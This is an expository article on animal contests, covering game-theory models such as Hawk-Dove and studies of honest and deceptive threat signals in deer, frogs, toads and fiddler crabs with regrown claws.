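# Bluffing and honest signals of fighting ability and resolve in animal contests

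## Why animals threaten, and why a threat might be believed

An animal contest is a dispute between two animals over something only one can have, such as a burrow, a mate or a place to feed. Most contests between members of the same species end without serious injury. The rivals call at each other, raise a claw or spread their feathers until one of them leaves. The animal that leaves has acted on a threat, and some threats are false. The claw may be weaker than it looks, or its owner may be unwilling to use it. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about why animals heed threats that a rival could fake, and how common false threats can become before animals do better by ignoring all threats.

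### What rivals gain by not fighting

Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, tried to explain such restraint. The accepted explanation at the time was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. But selection acts mainly on individuals, and a snake that bit its rivals might well win more contests and leave more young, even if this harmed the species. Maynard Smith and Price therefore looked for an explanation in which restraint benefited the animal that showed it, using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The animals do not have to reason. As Maynard Smith (1989) put it in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, "natural selection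 replaces reason", because behaviour that leads to more offspring becomes more common.

The simplest version of the argument is the Hawk-Dove game, which Maynard Smith recalled inventing in Chicago during the Vietnam War, in an interview for Web of Stories. Suppose that a resource is worth 4 and a serious injury costs 10, both measured in reproductive success. All the animals are equally strong. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury. A Dove displays, and retreats unhurt if its opponent attacks. The average gains are these:

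| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk gains | −3 | 4 |
| A Dove gains | 0 | 2 |

When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each averages −3. Two Doves each get the resource, worth 4, half the time, so each averages 2.

In a population of Doves, a rare Hawk gains 4 per contest while the Doves gain 2, so Hawks spread. In a population of Hawks, a rare Dove gains nothing while the Hawks lose 3, so Doves spread. The two do equally well when Hawks make up 40% of the population, because a Hawk then gains an average of 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 per contest and a Dove gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If Hawks become more common than that, they do worse than Doves and their share falls; if they become rarer, it rises.

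Playing Hawk 40% of the time is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can beat it. A population can reach the same balance if 40% of its members always play Hawk. Similar mixtures occur in real animals. After the 1973 paper, Maynard Smith learnt that his colleague Geoff Parker had already found dung flies doing sometimes one thing and sometimes another, as the theory predicted.

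The 40% is the value of the prize (4) divided by the harm from injury (10), so more serious injuries mean fewer Hawks. Leimar and McNamara (2023) note in *Game theory in biology* that when the value of the prize exceeds the harm from injury, the stable strategy is to fight every time. Newly emerged honeybee queens come close to this extreme. They fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony and a loser has no other prospects.

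For animals that do have other prospects, fighting is wasteful, and both rivals would gain by avoiding it. At the 40% balance, 16% of contests are fights between two Hawks. Each of these fights leaves the pair with a total of 4 − 10 = −6, whereas they would have had 4 if the eventual loser had left at the start. The rivals disagree completely about who should get the resource, but both prefer to avoid an injurious fight, as Hurd (2010) points out in *Honest Signaling*. If they could find out beforehand who would win, the weaker would do best to leave, and the stronger would get the resource without risking injury.

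Real contests give animals time to assess each other. Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw (2024), in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, model a contest as three stages: display from a distance, light physical contact, and a full fight, with a chance to withdraw before each escalation. Males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala* roughly follow this pattern. Their early displays take little effort and are not very informative. More demanding and revealing displays come later, in long contests between well-matched fish.

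Animals can also test a threat by approaching, touching or attacking the rival that made it, which biologists call probing. Maynard Smith and Price thought that cats probably probe in small steps, because their teeth and claws could make a large step fatal. Their 1973 paper used a computer simulation, not the Hawk-Dove game, and ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. Two of the strategies are relevant to probing. "Mouse" displays throughout the contest but flees from any dangerous attack. "Prober-Retaliator" also usually displays, but it attacks unprovoked on 5% of its moves and continues if the opponent fails to hit back. Probing was beneficial only against Mice. Once Mice made up more than 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator displaced the otherwise successful "Retaliator", which never attacked first but hit back when attacked. According to Leimar and McNamara, other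 biologists soon questioned the numbers behind the paper's claim that Retaliator was an ESS, so the exact 7% deserves little weight. The more reliable finding is that testing a threat is worth the risk only if enough of the animals that threaten would not back it up. Maynard Smith and Price remarked that a real population always contains some of these animals, because some of its members are young, old, sick or injured.

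### Strength and willingness

An animal facing a rival would benefit from knowing the rival's fighting ability and its resolve. Fighting ability, which researchers often call resource-holding potential (RHP), is how likely an animal is to win an all-out fight. The heavier of two funnel-web spiders, for example, has the greater fighting ability, other things being equal. Resolve is how far an animal is willing to escalate or persist, whatever its strength. In an example from Hurd, a territorial male may be readier to attack an intruder while the female nesting on his territory is fertile, even though he is no stronger than he was the week before. A threat can therefore be false about either the animal's fighting ability or its willingness to attack.

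Among male elephants, the weaker of two rivals can be the more resolute. Bulls grow for most of their lives, so a 40-year-old may weigh twice as much as a 20-year-old and stand 30% taller, and the smaller of two bulls ordinarily gives way. But adult bulls also go through musth, a recurring state of raised testosterone and aggression. A bull in musth temporarily dominates bulls that are not, including larger ones that normally outrank him (Hollister-Smith, Poole and colleagues, 2007, *Age, musth and paternity success in wild male African elephants, Loxodonta africana*). He also loses weight, and his condition visibly deteriorates as musth goes on. The hormones may add to his fighting ability, but they probably do not make up for a large difference in size. More likely, the smaller bull wins because he is temporarily willing to escalate further than the larger one. When both bulls are in musth,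 or neither is, the larger usually wins (Wyse, Hardy and colleagues, 2017, *The impact of competition on elephant musth strategies*). Musth contests consist mostly of threats and rarely become potentially lethal fights.

### Signals, honest and false

A signal is a trait or act that evolved because it changes the behaviour of those who perceive it. The animal that gives it is the signaller and the animal that responds is the receiver. A toad's croak is a signal, but the rustle of a mouse in the grass is not, even if an owl hears it and strikes, because the rustle did not evolve to influence owls. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, count the length of a bird's tail as a signal, though not the tail itself, if selection has lengthened the tail beyond what flight requires because the extra length influences others.

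An honest signal is one from which receivers can, on average, correctly infer strength or resolve. No signal is perfect. Larger male frogs, for example, tend to have deeper calls, but the correlation is often rather low. Searcy and Nowicki count such a call as honest if listeners do better by using it than by ignoring it, so an honest signal can still regularly mislead some receivers.

A bluff is a signal that overstates the signaller's strength or resolve and benefits the signaller if believed. Some male fiddler crabs that lose the large claw grow a lighter, less robust replacement that looks like the original, so a rival may retreat from a claw that is weaker than it looks. The crab need not know it is bluffing. Searcy and Nowicki adopt a definition of deception that uses no mental terms. A signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that would benefit the receiver if the signal's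 usual meaning were true, that meaning is false on this occasion, and the signaller benefits. If the signaller does not benefit, they call it an error. Whether animals also form intentions and attribute beliefs to each other is a serious question, but the evolutionary argument does not depend on the answer, because a crab that keeps its burrow with a weak claw benefits either way.

Some signals are much harder to fake than others. An index is a signal that physics or anatomy ties to the quality it shows. Funnel-web spiders competing for a web vibrate it early in the fight, which reveals any difference in their weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Maynard Smith writes that gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can make it a winner. The spiders therefore respond to weight as transmitted through the web, which a light spider has no obvious way to fake on its own.

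A conventional signal, by contrast, can be given by any individual, and its meaning does not depend on what it takes to produce. Hurd's test is whether two signals could swap meanings, as a raised thumb and a raised middle finger could. The usual animal examples are the "badges of status" of many birds, patches of plumage that go with rank. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, observe that such badges need not be honest, since a dark patch of feathers does not make its owner strong.

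### Why threats should collapse, and have not

The difficulty is clearest for conventional signals. If only strong animals give a certain display and rivals retreat on seeing it, a weak animal that also gives it will win the prize without a fight, where it would otherwise have left with nothing. If this tendency is heritable, it spreads, and the display becomes a poorer guide to strength. When every animal gives the display, it is no guide at all, and receivers that ignore it do at least as well as those that retreat, and usually better. Once receivers ignore it, the display brings no advantage, and selection will remove it if it takes any time or energy. The same reasoning applies to resolve, since animals would signal the highest willingness to fight regardless of what they will do. Yet Searcy and Nowicki remark that signalling is nowhere more common than in aggressive conflicts.

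In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price noted that the best response to an opponent that fights recklessly is to leave at once. An animal would therefore benefit from faking uncontrollable rage, but once most animals did so, it would benefit others to discount the rage and "call the bluff". They suggested that musth in elephants might be an exception, because a dark secretion runs down the bull's face from his temporal glands, and they thought no elephant could fake this.

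Biologists have changed their minds more than once about how animals resolve this difficulty. Many ethologists, the biologists who founded the study of animal behaviour, had thought that displays exchanged information to the benefit of both sides. Early game theorists were more pessimistic about signals of resolve. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) asked whether a contestant should reveal how long it means to continue, and answered "no", since a rival could use the information to outlast it. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs extended this scepticism to signals in general. They argued that a signaller signals to manipulate the receiver into doing something that benefits the signaller, and that any information in the signal is likely to be false. Searcy and Nowicki quote their advice that it is "probably better to abandon the concept of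 information altogether".

That position ran into the other half of the problem, which is that receivers that gain nothing, on average, from responding should evolve to stop, leaving nobody to manipulate. During the 1980s Magnus Enquist and others built models in which honest signals were stable, provided that signalling had the right kind of drawback. By 1990 Alan Grafen's models had made honesty look so secure that he asked what had happened to cheating. Dawkins and Guilford offered one answer in 1991. Finding out a rival's true strength takes time and energy and carries risk. When the extra information isn't worth the effort and risk, receivers will settle for a low-effort signal that some animals fake. Probing brings little benefit while fakes are rare but more as they become common, which limits faking without eliminating it.

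Most biologists now accept that honest and false signals can coexist. Hurd compares the receiver to someone in a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit, so people still accept the bills but give only $19 worth of goods for each. The proportion of bluffs that receivers will tolerate depends on how much harm they risk by checking. Using the Hawk-Dove values, suppose a receiver wins a resource worth 4 if it challenges a bluffer, loses 10 through injury if it challenges a truly strong rival, and gets nothing if it retreats. Challenging is then better on average than retreating only if more than 10 in 14 threats, about 71%, are bluffs. If the receiver could instead test the threat in a way that lost it only 1 when the rival was strong, challenging would be better once bluffs exceeded 20%. These values are invented, but they illustrate why Searcy and Nowicki say that deception could in principle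 be the rule rather than the exception.

Leimar and McNamara regard honest signals of size and strength as well established, but report much less agreement on whether signals of resolve can be stable. Modellers also disagree about whether honest signallers and cheats can coexist. One group reported that no stable mixture of the two evolved in their simulations. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, reran the problem with that group's larger set of strategies and found that both honest and mixed populations evolved readily, as long as the simulation began with a few strategies rather than a random assortment of all of them. Hurd doubts that "honest" and "deceptive" are the best words. An animal that responds to a threat that is true half the time may simply be gambling, with behaviour that evolution has fitted to those odds.

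Biologists have proposed several explanations for why threats are as reliable as they are. Some signals, called indices, may be physically impossible to fake. Producing others may harm a weak animal more than a strong one, an idea that grew out of Amotz Zahavi's much-criticised handicap principle. Opponents may also attack animals that threaten. In several bird species, dominant individuals attack birds with high-status plumage more than birds with subordinate plumage. A display may leave the signaller open to a counterattack, or receivers may remember which individuals have bluffed before. Rivals' shared interest in avoiding injury may also help keep threats reliable. These explanations are not mutually exclusive, and the distinctions between them are not always clear. Even a deep voice, the standard example of an index, depends on vocal cords whose length can vary somewhat among animals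 of the same body size.

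## Red deer, toads and frogs: calls tied to body size

Larger animals tend to have deeper voices, and an animal that cannot deepen its voice cannot use it to bluff about its size. Textbooks therefore often cite the pitch of a frog's call as a signal that no animal can fake. The other standard example is the roaring of red deer stags, which is hard to fake partly because it takes stamina. Both examples come from field studies of the late 1970s. Biologists have since found that stags and some frogs can make themselves sound larger, and that male bullfrogs seem to ignore pitch when deciding whether to attack.

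### Roaring as a test of stamina

Red deer stags compete for harems during the rut, the breeding season in September and October. They fight by locking antlers and pushing, which injures some stags and occasionally kills one. Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon studied four ruts on the Scottish island of Rum, from 1974 to 1977, to find out whether roaring helps stags avoid fights. Their team could individually recognise 60 or 70 females and about as many males across about 12 square kilometres. They counted roars and fights, noted how exchanges of displays ended, and sometimes kept watch in shifts for 24 hours. They also played recorded roars to stags, sometimes through a speaker big enough for a rock concert, because stags did not respond well to a tinny sound.

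Their 1979 paper concluded that roaring contests let stags assess each other's fighting ability when neither is obviously larger. Clutton-Brock explained the reasoning in an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Clutton-Brock and Albon 1979*. A rutting stag roars several times a minute, day and night, and does not feed. His roars are loudest and most frequent early in the rut, then become quieter and rarer as he tires. He stops roaring once he has been defeated and has lost his harem. Roaring and pushing both depend on the condition of his muscles, so a stag too exhausted to push hard is also too exhausted to keep up with a fresh rival's roars. Rivals can therefore learn from his roaring how tired he is, which they can't judge from body size, since even a very large stag may be worn out.

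If neither stag leaves after the roaring, the two may walk side by side, which lets each see the other's size and condition at close range. If neither leaves after that, they lock antlers. Leimar and McNamara note that contests between male cichlids escalate in a broadly similar way.

It is unclear from the 1979 data whether stags attend to a rival's average roaring rate, his maximum rate or the number of roars in each bout. Stags also wallow, urinate copiously and thrash the vegetation, so smell and sight probably contribute to how they assess rivals.

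Whether roaring is strictly an index is also debatable. In *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry distinguish indices from signals that an animal could fake, but only at too high a cost. Clutton-Brock thought that a weak stag could not keep up the roaring, and contrasted this with Zahavi's handicap principle. But a tired stag might manage some extra roars by spending energy that he would need in a fight. If so, "too costly to fake" describes roaring at least as well as "index" does.

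### A small toad with a deep croak

In 1978, Nick Davies and Tim Halliday tested whether male common toads respond to a rival's call or to something else about him. A male toad clasps a female until she spawns, while other males try to dislodge him. Davies and Halliday silenced the clasping males and played croaks from a loudspeaker instead. Each of 24 attackers faced either a small or a large defender, and heard both the high croaks of a small toad and the deep croaks of a large one.

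Attackers persisted more against a small defender when they heard high croaks than when they heard deep ones. Bee (2002), in *Territorial male bullfrogs (Rana catesbeiana) do not assess fighting ability...*, later calculated that pitch accounted for about 35% of the variation in the number of attacks and 48% of the variation in the time males spent attacking. In effect, the experiment gave small toads a bluff they could not have produced themselves, and the bluff partly protected them.

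Pitch made no such difference when the defender was large. An attacker wrestling with a large toad can presumably see and feel its size, whatever it sounds like. So even in this classic case, the croak is one of several cues to size.

### How a body shapes a voice

A call can reveal an animal's size through its pitch and its formants. Pitch depends on how fast air makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate, and larger, heavier folds vibrate more slowly. Formants are resonances of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose), which strengthens some frequencies more than others as sound passes through it. They are lower and closer together in a longer tract. An animal can change either its pitch or its formants without changing the other, so one may be a good guide to size while the other is useless.

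In frogs, pitch is usually the better-studied guide to body size. It depends on the mass and shape of the larynx, which grows with the body. Among the male bullfrogs that Bee recorded in Missouri, a call at 95 hertz (vibrations per second) corresponded to a body length of 177 millimetres, and a call at 125 hertz to 117 millimetres.

In adult red deer stags, by contrast, neither the length of the vocal folds nor the pitch of the roar correlates with body weight, so rivals appear to ignore pitch. Garcia, Charlton and colleagues (2013), in *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0) to Assess Rivals?*, played altered roars to eight harem-holding stags in London's Richmond Park. They changed only the pitch, to 70, 100, 130 or 160 hertz, which covers most of the natural range. In 32 trials the stags looked towards the loudspeaker every time, roared back in 30 and approached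 in 16. None of these responses depended reliably on pitch, though eight stags are too few to rule out a small effect.

Formants track a stag's size. In earlier experiments, stags responded more strongly to roars with a larger male's formants than to roars with a smaller male's. This shows that stags notice the difference, but not that they retreat from males that sound larger. A stag holding a harem may respond most strongly to a large intruder because such a rival is the greatest threat to it.

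### Stretching the vocal tract

Formants indicate body size only as reliably as vocal tract length does, and a roaring stag can lengthen his vocal tract by pulling his larynx down towards his breastbone, which lowers the formants. Fallow deer bucks do the same when they groan. According to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*, they lengthen the tract by an average of 52%. In a simple tube, the spacing between resonances is inversely proportional to length, so this would narrow the spacing by about a third and make a buck sound much larger than he would with his larynx at rest.

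Yet the lowest formants that a buck or stag can produce remain an accurate guide to his size, because the larynx can descend only as far as the breastbone, and that distance is greater in a larger animal. Suppose that two bucks have vocal tracts 40 and 50 centimetres long at rest, and both lengthen them by 52%, to 60.8 and 76 centimetres. The second tract is still 25% longer than the first, so a rival that has only ever heard calls made with lengthened tracts can compare the two bucks as well as if neither had lengthened his.

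Lowering the larynx may have begun as a bluff. The first males to do it would have gained by sounding larger than they were to rivals used to unstretched calls. Once all males do it, none gains an advantage over the others, but a male that stopped would sound smaller than he is. By the definition of deception that Searcy and Nowicki use, a fully stretched call is no longer deceptive, because it usually indicates the caller's size accurately.

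It is harder to say how much the calls matter in practice. *Low Frequency Groans Indicate Larger and More Dominant Fallow Deer (Dama dama) Males* reports that bucks settle most of their dominance relationships before the rut, when they live together and do not yet groan. Groans probably matter most later, when fights change the ranking and when rivals are far apart or meet in the dark.

### Frogs that lower their pitch

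Exaggeration is harmless to listeners if every male exaggerates by the same proportion, but in some frogs the amount depends on the male and his opponent. Bee, Perrill and Owen (1999), in *Size assessment in simulated territorial encounters between male green frogs*, played synthetic calls to males on their territories to simulate small, medium and large intruders. The males answered all three with deeper calls than usual. In this experiment and a follow-up, they lowered their pitch more in response to the 350-hertz call of a large intruder than to the 400- or 450-hertz calls of smaller ones. Small males showed this difference most clearly.

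These adjustments narrow the gap in pitch between small and large males. Suppose a small male normally calls at 450 hertz and a large one at 350. If the small male lowers his pitch to 420 hertz and the large one doesn't change his, the gap falls from 100 hertz to 70. A rival can still tell which is larger, but is more likely to mistake a small male for a medium-sized one.

Cricket frogs also make themselves sound larger. Wagner found in 1989 that males lowered their pitch more in response to deeper calls, and that the males that sounded smallest relative to their opponent lowered it most. Larger males tend to win wrestling matches in this species, so a small male has reason to hide his size. Males still use pitch to judge rivals. In Wagner's playbacks, many retreated or stopped calling when they heard a deep call, and males were more likely to attack a loudspeaker that played a high one.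 Dashtbali and colleagues cite cricket frogs as evidence that even a rather weak correlation between a signal and fighting ability can keep rivals responding to the signal, particularly if nothing more reliable is available.

Unreliable calls may also persist because checking them is dangerous. Rowell, whose model of deception The New York Times (2006) reported, argued that a green frog that ignores a deep call and attacks may find that the caller really is large.

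Male bullfrogs, by contrast, appear to respond similarly whatever size of rival a call suggests. Bee played synthetic calls to 82 territorial males from a loudspeaker six metres away. The calls simulated a large male for 24 subjects, a small male for 24, and a male of the subject's own size for 34. In each group, 58% to 59% of the males charged all the way to the loudspeaker. Neither the number of aggressive calls nor the time that males took to lose interest depended reliably on the simulated size. The calls simulating large and small males differed by 30 hertz, and earlier work had shown that bullfrogs can distinguish calls as little as 9 to 12 hertz apart. The experiment was also big enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the average in five earlier studies of other frogs and toads.

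Some bullfrogs may still have been reluctant to challenge a deep voice. Bee counted only males that answered the first broadcasts with an aggressive call. Twelve males at first did not, and eight of them had heard the large male's call. Five of those eight responded to the same call on a later night, so Bee suspected another cause.

Bee speculates that bullfrogs may discount pitch because testing a rival directly is not very dangerous. They wrestle by trying to clasp and submerge each other, sometimes for more than an hour, but probably seldom suffer serious injury. Pitch is also not fully reliable, because bullfrogs lower it when defending a territory. The idea would fit the earlier calculation that receivers should tolerate fewer bluffs when checking does them less harm. The distance of the loudspeaker or something missing from the synthetic calls might also explain the result. Bullfrogs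 do seem to assess size somehow, because rivals that wrestle are closer in size than those that settle a dispute by display.

A frog that lowers its pitch is not necessarily bluffing. Bullfrogs gave their deeper calls after an aggressive call, so a drop in pitch might truthfully signal resolve while misrepresenting size. Bee, Schwartz and Summers (2013), in *All's well that begins Wells*, regard bluffing as a hypothesis that still needs testing in more species. In *Assessment and communication in gray treefrog aggressive interactions*, Reichert found that size had little influence on who won, so even a perfect guide to size would be of limited use in that species.

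### A model of exaggeration

Dashtbali and colleagues modelled mathematically how far such exaggeration should go. Each male has a body size, B, and a signal of size S. At the display stage, his rival perceives his fighting ability as (1 + S)B and cannot tell how much of this comes from the body and how much from the signal. His actual ability is also (1 + S)B if the signal is honest, like antlers that a stag fights with, but only B if it is dishonest. Dashtbali and colleagues classify deep calls, raised fur and erect postures as dishonest, along with the weak regrown claws of some fiddler crabs.

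Consider a male with the larger signal facing a rival with the larger body:

| | Male with the larger signal | Male with the larger body |
|---|---|---|
| Body size, B | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Signal size, S | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Perceived ability, (1 + S)B | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Actual ability if the signal is honest, (1 + S)B | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Actual ability if the signal is dishonest, B | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The male with the larger signal appears slightly stronger. In the model's standard version, a male's chance of winning a fight is his share of the pair's combined actual ability. If the signal is honest, this male wins 51% of fights (3.15 / (3.15 + 3.04)). If it is dishonest, he wins 48% (1.5 / (1.5 + 1.6)).

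The signal can reverse the apparent order of two males only if they are close in size. In the model, signals vary by up to 10% either side of the average, and body sizes by up to 40%. If the average signal is 1, the multiplier (1 + S) ranges only from 1.9 to 2.1, so a smaller male can look stronger only if his rival is less than about 10.5% larger. As with the deer, exaggeration that all males share cancels out when a rival compares them, so only differences in exaggeration mislead.

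The males move from display to contact, and from contact to a fight, only if both choose to. Contact leaves both slightly worse off but gives them a more accurate impression, and it reveals actual rather than perceived ability. A fight harms the loser.

In a model by Dashtbali and colleagues, body size, signal size and willingness to escalate evolved together. Both honest and dishonest signals grew far larger than would be best if males did not compete. Honest signals grew larger than dishonest ones because a weapon is useful at every stage of a contest, while a dishonest signal is useful only until the rivals touch. This fits Leimar and McNamara's description of real weapons, which tend to start out small and dangerous and become larger and more useful for display. Willingness to escalate hardly differed between the two cases because it depended mainly on the value of the prize and the harm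 from losing, which were the same in both.

Once losing a fight was harmful enough that some males withdrew after contact, increasing the harm further made males less willing to go from contact to a fight but more willing to go from display to contact. Contact had become a safer way to find out who was stronger because it led to a fight less often. Dishonest signals then became smaller, since they worked only at the display stage and fewer contests ended there. Dashtbali and colleagues suggest testing the prediction that, in real animals, dishonest signals are largest where rivals settle most contests at a distance.

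Males in the model have to heed exaggerated signals because they cannot ignore the signal without also ignoring body size, so the model does not show that rivals ought to heed them. It also assumes that honest and dishonest signals take equal effort to produce. In reality dishonest signals may often take less, which could favour more of them. Finally, the model treats the size of a male's signal as independent of the size of his body. In green frogs, small males adjust their pitch most when they face a large rival, and such exaggeration would mislead rivals more often than the random differences in the model.

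## Fiddler crabs: regrown claws that look strong

In the model by Dashtbali and colleagues, a dishonest signal helps a male only until he and his rival touch. Some male fiddler crabs carry such a signal for the rest of their lives after losing their large claw. The claw that replaces it is about as long but closes with less force, and other males appear to treat the two kinds of claw alike. This bluff is easier to study than a frog's lowered pitch because a biologist can see which kind of claw a crab has and measure how hard it pinches.

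### How a male regrows his claw

Fiddler crabs live on tidal mudflats, often in dense colonies, and shelter from predators and high tides in burrows. Females have two small claws for feeding. A male has one small claw and one large one, which can make up 40% of his body mass. He waves the large claw to attract females, who in many species mate in his burrow and incubate their eggs there. He also uses it to fight neighbours and intruders, which are wandering males that have no burrow and want his. Rivals often begin by lining up their claws, which lets them compare lengths. They may then push, lock claws and try to fling each other.

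Males also respond to a rival's claw from a distance. In *Biomimetic robots reveal flexible adjustment of sexual signalling in a wild invertebrate*, wild males faced a robotic crab with either a large or a small claw. They were more likely to stay above ground when the robot waved than when it kept still, and this response was stronger when the robot's claw was small.

A male can detach his large claw at the base, much as a lizard sheds its tail. He may do so when a predator grabs the claw, when a fight escalates or when he has trouble moulting, and losing it can save his life. *Fiddler crab claws work as a deflection antipredator defence* presents evidence that the claw's conspicuous colour draws predators' attacks away from the body.

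Crabs grow by moulting, and a new claw takes several moults to reach full size. In *The influence of the post-autotomy regeneration of a sexual trait*, Ribeiro, Farías and colleagues (2025) studied this regrowth in an Argentine species, *Leptuca uruguayensis*. They kept 120 males in the laboratory and made half of them shed the large claw by squeezing it with forceps. The claw that appeared at the next moult was short and roughly in proportion to the crab's body, whereas an original claw is disproportionately large. They also made 12 small males on a mudflat shed their large claws, then enclosed each male in plastic mesh for about five months, long enough for several moults. By the end, the new claws were much further developed, though still less robust than the population average.

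Males may wait to fight until the new claw looks convincing. For *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, Muramatsu and Koga filmed 138 fights in a Japanese population of *Uca lactea*, and no male in them had a regrown claw that was clearly still short.

### A long claw with little muscle

A crab's claw has a palm, which holds the muscle, and two fingers, one of which moves. A regrown claw has longer, slimmer fingers and a smaller palm than an original claw of the same length. It is also lighter and often lacks the teeth that line the inside of an original.

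A regrown claw's long finger weakens its pinch because the claw works as a lever. The muscle pulls on the base of the movable finger, and less of that force reaches the tip when the finger is longer. If the muscle pulls 3 millimetres from the pivot, a finger 11 millimetres long delivers 3/11 of the muscle's force at its tip, or 27%, while a finger 13.5 millimetres long delivers 22%. A regrown claw also has less muscle, which weakens the pinch further.

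Measurements of 104 male two-toned fiddler crabs (*Uca vomeris*) from Queensland confirm both effects. Regrown claws had less muscle and worse leverage than originals of the same size. They were also weaker than originals with the same mass of muscle. The worse leverage probably explains some of this weakness, but the muscle itself may also be less effective. Three enzymes that help muscles release energy were equally active in both kinds of claw, so an shortage of these enzymes does not seem to be the cause. The muscle fibres may attach at a different angle or have a poorer nerve supply.

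A claw with less muscle also takes less energy to maintain. Bywater, White and Wilson (2014), in *Metabolic incentives for dishonest signals of strength in crustaceans*, found that original claws of the two-toned crab used 43% more oxygen than regrown ones. They suggest that saving this energy gives crabs an incentive to bluff, in addition to any contests the claw helps them win.

Even original claws are a compromise between display and fighting, because waving favors a long, light claw and pinching favors a short, heavy one. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* compared species and found that those with longer or broader claws for their weight tended to pinch less forcefully. *Uca terpsichores* is an exception, with a claw that is both unusually broad for its weight and unusually strong. Still, the trade-off helps explain why a crab with limited energy might restore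 a claw's length before its strength.

### Rivals do not single out regrown claws

Patricia Backwell and colleagues described the bluff in *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab* (2000), a study of *Uca annulipes*. Biologists have since moved several fiddler crab species out of the genus *Uca*, but most of the research uses the older names. Between 16% and 44% of males in this species have regrown claws, which stay slender however many times the crab moults. Males with original claws would probably have beaten males with regrown ones in an escalated fight, but they did not single them out as opponents. Females did not discriminate against males with regrown claws either.

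In *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*, Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008) studied *Uca mjoebergi*, a small species that lives near Darwin in northern Australia. They caught every male in 25 randomly placed plots of one square metre. Of the 269 males, 20 (7.4%) had regrown claws. The share was 3.9% among small males and 10.7% among large ones, presumably because larger males are older and have had more time to lose a claw.

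The team then watched burrow owners for half an hour each and counted aggressive approaches by wandering males. Wandering males approached 28 of the 77 owners with regrown claws (36%) and 27 of the 86 with original claws (31%). Reaney and colleagues conclude that males cannot tell regrown claws from original ones by sight, although a human observer can.

Samples of this size could miss a moderate preference, and a crab might notice the difference without acting on it. Still, the Japanese fights support the same conclusion. Muramatsu and Koga counted 42 fights between a male with an original claw and a male with a regrown one, close to the roughly 40 expected if claw type made no difference to who fought whom.

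Reaney and colleagues suggest that regrown claws may be too rare near Darwin for males to benefit much from recognising them. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because male *U. annulipes* don't single out regrown claws either, even though such claws can be six times as common in that species. The visible differences may be too slight for a crab to use at a safe distance.

Owners with regrown claws faced about as many challenges as other owners but lost their burrows sooner. Reaney and colleagues followed 27 pairs of neighbouring males with claws of similar size. In each pair, one male had a regrown claw and the other had his original. The male with the regrown claw lost his burrow first in 20 pairs.

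Males with regrown claws also evicted other males less often when they needed a new burrow. Reaney and colleagues moved 44 males with original claws and 44 with regrown claws at least a metre from home and followed them until they had a new burrow. Thirty of the males with original claws evicted another male, compared with 18 of those with regrown claws. The other 26 males with regrown claws evicted a female or moved into an empty burrow. Males with regrown claws took no longer on average to get a burrow than males with original claws, and they travelled no farther. A male with a weak claw can therefore avoid many of the fights that would reveal its weakness, if he can find a burrow that no male is defending.

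### Females and the quality of the burrow

A female fiddler crab approaches a waving male, may enter his burrow to inspect it, and stays if she accepts him. Reaney and colleagues found that males with regrown claws did well at first. They waved as fast as their neighbours, and females approached 11 of the 77 males with regrown claws (14%) but only 3 of the 86 with original claws (3%). Six of the 46 males whose burrows a female entered had regrown claws, about as many as expected from how common such males were. But none of the 33 males that mated had a regrown claw.

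Reaney and colleagues infer that females were rejecting poor burrows, which males with weak claws had settled for because they could not win or hold better ones. If so, a female avoids most of the harm from the bluff without detecting it, because she inspects the burrow, and a male needs strength to get a good one.

The evidence for a mating disadvantage is weak, however. If 7.4% of males have regrown claws and claw type doesn't affect mating, about two or three of 33 mated males should have them, but there is about an 8% chance that none would. Backwell and colleagues had found no such disadvantage in *U. annulipes*. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, Clark and Backwell also found none in a 2016 paper subtitled "a lesson in sample sizes".

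The sand fiddler crab (*Uca pugilator*) of the western Atlantic provides better support for the role of burrows. In *Performance Capacity of Fiddler Crab Males With Regenerated Versus Original Claws*, McLain, McBrayer and colleagues (2010) found that males with regrown claws were less likely to own burrows that females would accept. These males also tended to own burrows outside the peak of the breeding season, when males fight less often.

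### Intruders choose their opponents, residents cannot

Reaney and colleagues did not explain why males that faced the usual number of challenges lost their burrows early. Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, investigated this in the same Darwin population by measuring what regrown claws can do and then recording fights.

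They measured each crab's closing force and pull resistance. For closing force, each crab pinched a pair of metal plates five times, with 20-minute rests between pinches, and the team kept its strongest pinch. For pull resistance, they let the crab enter a mesh-lined plastic tube, which served as an artificial burrow, and measured the force needed to drag it out by a thread glued to its shell. Fiddler crabs often fight inside burrows, so a male that is hard to dislodge should have an advantage.

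Original claws closed with more force than regrown ones, both overall and at the same claw length. A rival that judges a regrown claw by its length will therefore overestimate its closing force. Males with original claws and males with regrown claws did not differ in how strongly they resisted being pulled.

Lailvaux and colleagues also tested how well claw length indicates strength. Larger crabs have longer claws and are stronger, so the two could be related merely because both depend on body size. The researchers therefore controlled for body size statistically, in effect comparing males with equally wide shells. Males with longer original claws for their body size pinched harder and resisted pulling better, but neither relationship was statistically significant in males with regrown claws. Lailvaux and colleagues conclude that a regrown claw is a dishonest signal of both abilities.

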